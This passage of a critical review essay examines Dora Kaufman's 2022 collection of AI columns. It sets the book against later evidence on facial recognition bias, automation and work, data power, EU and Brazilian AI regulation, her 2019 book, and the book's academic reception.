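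The audit also tested a different task from the NIST test, classifying faces as male or female rather than determining whose they were. Grother and colleagues complained that people often cited gender-classification studies as evidence against face recognition.

Newer NIST tests still show differences in false positives by age, sex and race in some systems. In *FRTE Demographics*, which includes a table from March 2025, the agency attributes false positives mainly to anatomical similarity and notes that they occur even in pristine images, so better cameras alone will not remove them.

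A 2025 British test found gaps as large as those of 2019. Quinn, in *ICO Demands "Urgent Clarity" on Police Facial Recognition Bias*, reports on the system that police use to search their national database. When the person searched for was not in the database, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. A news report in the AI Incident Database adds that these figures came from a lower setting of the tool, and that the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm with no statistically significant bias.

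Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to keep using the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. A deputy commissioner at the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it was disappointing that nobody had told the office earlier. The decision to keep the system fits Kaufman's view that responsibility lies with people. It also shows that human supervision, her usual remedy, works only if the supervisors want fewer errors and can spot them. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that people are often poor at checking the faces a search returns.

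Kaufman may have been too pessimistic about audits. In 2021 she listed obstacles such as trade secrecy, regulators' lack of expertise and the need to repeat an audit whenever new data change a system. But NIST tested algorithms as their developers submitted them, and Buolamwini and Gebru audited commercial services from outside. Both teams measured which groups suffered more errors without having to explain how a network reached its answers. Regulators could do the same if the law gave them access to the systems and they had suitable test data.

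### Work and the power of data

The titles in the book's part on work refer to growing inequality and a class of "unemployable" people. In an April 2026 *Valor Econômico* column, *A IA não está entregando produtividade* (Kaufman, 2026), Kaufman is more concerned with who benefits. She reports Acemoğlu's view that AI is not yet raising productivity, and his 2024 estimate that it would add only 0.5% to 1% to GDP over a decade. Goldman Sachs had projected gains of 1.5% a year. Kaufman doubts the bank's assumption that displaced workers will find other productive work, and points to recent mass layoffs. She argues that in most cases AI replaces tasks rather than whole jobs.

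Automation can hurt workers even when it barely raises productivity, because a firm can replace people with a machine that is only slightly cheaper. Acemoğlu has called this "so-so" automation, in which workers lose wages and the economy gains almost nothing. Self-checkout tills are a common example. His 2024 estimate also depends on how many tasks firms can profitably automate, and AI systems can do many more tasks now than they could then.

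Kaufman suggests that workers have captured most of the gains from generative AI so far, by using it without telling their employers. She admits that she bases this on observing the market and has no solid empirical evidence. If she is right, AI may already be saving time that doesn't show up in company output, and the claim in her column's title that AI is not delivering productivity would be true mainly for employers.

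The book's titles on the data economy cover the exchange of personal data for free technology and whether the data users generate should be common or private property. Kaufman's 2024 article gives a fuller argument, drawing on Ariel Ezrachi and Maurice Stucke, who write on competition law. It argues that large technology companies can block innovations that threaten them because they control both data and the connections between services. Antitrust law concentrates on prices and output, so it can easily miss the harm from a free service, which may leave users with less privacy or fewer alternatives.

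That argument is stronger than her comparison of the companies' market values with countries' GDP. Market value is what investors will pay for all of a company's expected future profits, while GDP is one year's output, so comparing them is a poor way to judge power. Kaufman also sees that control over AI models may be weakening. She told Rodrigues and colleagues that within two weeks of DeepSeek-R1's release, developers were offering more than 700 models based on DeepSeek's. Such models give firms an alternative to American suppliers, but they do not reduce the platforms' control over users' data.

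### Regulation after the book

The last column in the book's part on regulation is titled "A autorregulamentação falhou: cabe ao poder público a tarefa de regular a IA" (self-regulation has failed, and regulating AI is the task of public authorities). In her 2024 article, Kaufman says self-regulation is limited partly because profit tends to prevail when it conflicts with the public interest. The British police case may complicate this argument, because public bodies also have their own interests and may withhold information from a regulator.

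The European Union regulates AI according to risk. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, and it became law in 2024. The Act bans some uses and puts heavier duties on high-risk ones, including systems that screen job applicants. Those duties were due to start in August 2026, but "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. A European company with a hiring system like Amazon's therefore does not have to meet them yet, although laws against discrimination still apply.

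Brazil's bill 2338/2023 grew out of a committee of 18 legal experts, which the Senate's president set up to replace three earlier bills. While the Senate was considering the bill, Kaufman wrote that it was a starting point but not yet ready to become law. After the Senate passed it in December 2024, Bioni, Mendes and Almeida (2025) defended its approach, in which duties grow with the risk of each use. A system that controls farm irrigation would not need an impact assessment, but one that decides who gets social assistance would have to meet stricter requirements.

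In May 2026 the bill was still under debate. An opinion article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned that the bill would create uncertainty unless it divided liability clearly among developers, suppliers and users and gave small firms separate rules. Kaufman had similarly criticized the European draft for not properly defining the chain of companies behind an AI system. The same problem makes it hard to keep humans responsible in practice, because a law has to specify which people are responsible.

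## Comparison with the 2019 book, and reception

Estação das Letras e Cores published Kaufman's earlier book, *A inteligência artificial irá suplantar a inteligência humana?* ("Will artificial intelligence surpass human intelligence?"), in 2019. Much of what can be said about its content comes from Kaufman's later citations of it. Her 2021 article cites it for the limits of deep learning, and Gonsales and Kaufman's paper on education cites it for the rise of deep learning, the growth of data, the origins of bias and what users give up for "free" services. None of these points answers the title question. Because these are self-citations, they show what Kaufman still found useful in the book, not how much it influenced anyone else.

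Gonsales and Kaufman submitted the education paper in July 2021, and the journal accepted it that November but published it only in July 2023. The paper is therefore better evidence of how Kaufman used the 2019 book while she was writing the columns than of how she saw it after ChatGPT was released.

### What carried over

Several points from the 2019 book have a counterpart among the columns that Kaufman collected in 2022. The match is one of subject only.

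| Point cited from the 2019 book | Related column titles in the 2022 book |
|---|---|
| Data have outgrown ordinary programming | Personalization, from Aristotle's speeches to algorithms |
| Bias can arise before anyone collects data | "Ethics by design" in developing technology |
| People pay for "free" services with data | Free technology in exchange for your data |
| Deep learning has limits | The quality of training data; interpretability and trust |

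The closest match is on free services. In the column's title, Kaufman calls the exchange a "simple swap" that brings out the best and worst of capitalism. But Gonsales and Kaufman give a reason to doubt that it is simple. Unlike a shopper paying with money, who at least knows the price, someone who posts on a social network does not know how long the post will stay visible, whom it will reach or what the platform will use it for.

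Gonsales and Kaufman attribute AI's current prominence to the good results of deep learning, the huge supply of digital data and faster processors, particularly graphics processing units (GPUs). Companies became interested because of the good results, which the data and processors helped make possible. GPUs suit neural networks because they can do thousands of small calculations at once, and an artificial neuron mostly multiplies and adds. In 2012, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest with a network trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs using two GPUs.

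Kaufman's 2019 explanation of why programmers needed a new method is less convincing. She wrote that the exponential growth of data makes traditional programming unworkable. Gonsales and Kaufman give the example of a social network or online shop that could not write code to identify its users' preferences and habits, so it has a learning system group them by behavior. But ordinary programs, such as banks' payment systems, handle enormous amounts of data every day.

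The education paper gives a better explanation. In a photograph taken at night, the pixels of a red car may be nearly black, and the car's outline changes with the angle of view. Handwritten rules cannot cover all such cases, whether there are a hundred photographs or a billion. This problem was not caused by the growth of data, which helped to solve it.

### What was new by 2022

At least ten of the 70 columns respond to events after 2019, which the earlier book could not have covered. Six are about covid-19, two are about documentaries from 2020, one is about the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI law, and one is about Lina Khan, who became chair of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2021.

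The pandemic added a subject to the book and also changed the privacy problem. When people give a service their data in exchange for using it, the collector is usually a company, and they can, at least in principle, do without the service. During the pandemic, governments had a public-health reason to track people, and refusing was sometimes harder. In the title of one column, Kaufman says that digital surveillance systems fight the coronavirus but threaten privacy and freedom. In another column, she compares life under covid-19 with E. M. Forster's story "The Machine Stops" (1909), in which people live alone in underground rooms and depend on a machine for nearly all contact with others.

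Brazil already had a general data protection law in 2019, but the European proposal came later, so Kaufman could give her "preliminary impressions" of it only in the 2022 book. Her regulation columns also discuss the Brazilian state and China, which, according to her column's title, has an ethics for data and AI but leaves unrestricted decision-making power with the government.

The 2019 book has one large question about the future on its cover, while the 2022 book addresses many questions about existing systems. This difference does not show that Kaufman changed her mind, since as a columnist she writes about what is in the news.

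Kaufman's emphasis shifted more clearly after 2022. Only one title in the book mentions fake news, as something that "also" affects businesses. In the 2025 interview with Rodrigues and colleagues, Kaufman discussed AI disinformation mainly as a danger to democracy. She cited Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, whose list of threats begins with mass-produced political disinformation. She also cited the economist Sergei Guriev, who found in December 2024 that such disinformation had not yet done substantial damage to democracies, perhaps because users had become more aware and fact-checkers more effective.

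In the same answer, Kaufman described the "Collingridge dilemma", which David Collingridge set out in 1980. A technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is widely used, and by then it is hard to control. Her own book, which came out just before ChatGPT, is a fair example of how hard it is to foresee such effects.

### The title question since 2019

Kaufman kept returning to whether AI would surpass human intelligence. One title in the 2022 book states that the technology is advancing fast but is still far from the human condition. Another opposes the predictions of James Lovelock, the British scientist known for the Gaia hypothesis. In *Novacene* (2019), Lovelock predicted that electronic beings that think 10,000 times faster than people would succeed humans as the leading intelligence on Earth. These titles and Kaufman's 2025 denial that artificial general intelligence is close suggest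 that her answer has consistently been "not yet". Nothing in the titles suggests that she answered differently in 2019.

The question is hard to answer because the Portuguese verb *suplantar* can mean either "surpass" or "replace". Chess programs have surpassed human players without replacing them, while self-checkout tills replace cashiers without being better at the job. Kaufman's arguments about what machines lack are mostly relevant to whether machines can surpass people, so they offer little reassurance to someone worried about being replaced.

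In 2025 Kaufman gave a more specific answer about creativity, using the example of the Jabuti Prize, one of Brazil's main book awards. In 2023 its jury disqualified Vicente Pessôa's illustrations for an edition of *Frankenstein* because Pessôa had made them with the image generator Midjourney. The organizers said that AI-generated works were not eligible, although the published rules did not mention this. Kaufman replied that Pessôa had worked back and forth with the program rather than just typing in a request. She compared the program to an advanced camera, saying that owning one does not make someone a photographer.

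This treats the program as an artist's instrument, and Kaufman gave a long history of such instruments. In 1973, Harold Cohen, a visiting researcher at Stanford, developed AARON, a program that could draw and paint. The Whitney Museum in New York exhibited some of AARON's work in 2024.

Kaufman defined creativity as adding an innovative contribution to what already exists. She then argued that the output of generative AI is new but not necessarily creative, because the system extracts patterns from existing work. Her definition alone doesn't show that machines can't be creative, since a program that finds a new mathematical proof has added something innovative by almost any standard. To reserve creativity for humans, she needs further conditions, which she takes from psychologists. Vlad Glaveanu and Constance de Saint Laurent hold that creative work also involves meaning and value, which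 only people assign, and according to a 2023 manifesto from the University of Nebraska, it requires an intention to create.

Those conditions make the claim easier to defend but less informative about what machines can produce. An illustrator can lose a commission to an image generator even if the program has no intentions. Kaufman's conclusion that generative AI complements human creativity without replacing it may be right about the meaning of "creative", but it does not establish what will happen to creative jobs.

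Kaufman has given culture more attention since the 2022 book. In October 2026, *Falas WW #64*, from the advertising trade publication Meio & Mensagem, featured her on AI in art and advertising, including authorship and the challenges for Brazilian culture.

### Two academic reviews

The first review, a two-page piece by Suaiden in an information science journal at the University of Brasília, came out within months of the last column. The journal's abstract labels the piece a review but includes no verdict on the book. Suaiden's background fits Kaufman's interest in AI literacy. A librarian by training, he had directed the university's central library and Brazil's national institute for scientific and technical information. He also developed a method of digital inclusion that Federal District law made compulsory in public schools.

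The journal later published Suaiden's *Nexus* (2025), a four-page review of Yuval Noah Harari's more famous book on the history of information networks. It is longer than Suaiden's review of Kaufman's book. The two popular accounts differ sharply on what AI is. Harari presents it as an agent that can make decisions and create ideas by itself, which is close to the picture Kaufman set out to correct.

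Magalhães, then a master's student in communication at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais, reviewed the book in June 2025 for *Signos do Consumo*, a University of São Paulo journal on advertising and consumption. According to the review's abstract, Kaufman argues that AI has no intelligence of its own, but an advanced statistical ability to identify patterns and optimize processes. Magalhães was summarizing the whole book, so the abstract is better evidence of the book's position than the column titles are, and it supports reading "pure statistics" as a claim about AI in general, not only about its use against covid-19.

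The abstract also emphasizes Kaufman's call for interdisciplinary work, with both the exact sciences and the humanities contributing to a critical understanding of technology. In the title of one of her columns, she adds that "joining fields" is not enough and that people have to build bridges between them.

Gonsales and Kaufman object that Brazil's 2018 guidelines for secondary education mention AI only in the mathematics curriculum, which leaves out its effects on society. They have a good point, since a mathematics teacher has little reason to discuss who labeled the data. But students can work out in mathematics how a wrong label changes a weight, and if every teacher is responsible for covering AI, it can easily happen that none does. A school would probably need to make someone responsible for connecting the mathematics to the social effects.

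In *Os signos do consumo* (2025), the journal's editors called the book a "relevant work" and praised Magalhães for following its critical and interdisciplinary stance with great fidelity. Such fidelity is useful in a summary, but a reviewer who follows an author closely is less likely to say where she is wrong. The review's record lists only Kaufman's book as a reference. The review's abstract does not mention generative AI, although ChatGPT had been out for more than two years. The same issue carried an article on a Volkswagen commercial that had used AI to "resurrect" the singer Elis Regina for a duet with her daughter.

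No sustained criticism of the book seems to have appeared, and neither the two abstracts nor the editorial contain an objection. This is weak evidence that specialists agree with Kaufman, because short academic reviews often describe more than they evaluate, and researchers have little reason to write a long rebuttal of a collection of magazine columns. Both reviewers also came from outside computer science. The computer scientists Cozman and Geiger wrote the preface and afterword, but these are part of the book, not independent assessments. Amaral and Xavier disagreed with Kaufman's general position on language models in 2022, but their paper was not a review of her book.

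### Readers and use

The library of Brazil's Federal Senate posted the book's contents page online, so people working on the country's AI bill could have consulted the book. This does not show that any senator or adviser read it, or that it affected the bill.

Biographical notes on Kaufman still cite the book as a credential. The note in Rodrigues and colleagues' volume calls her the author of several books but names only the 2019 and 2022 titles. The speaker page of Rio2C, a Brazilian conference for the creative industries, lists the same two. Her 2026 columns in *Valor Econômico* also identify her as the author of *Desmistificando a inteligência artificial*.
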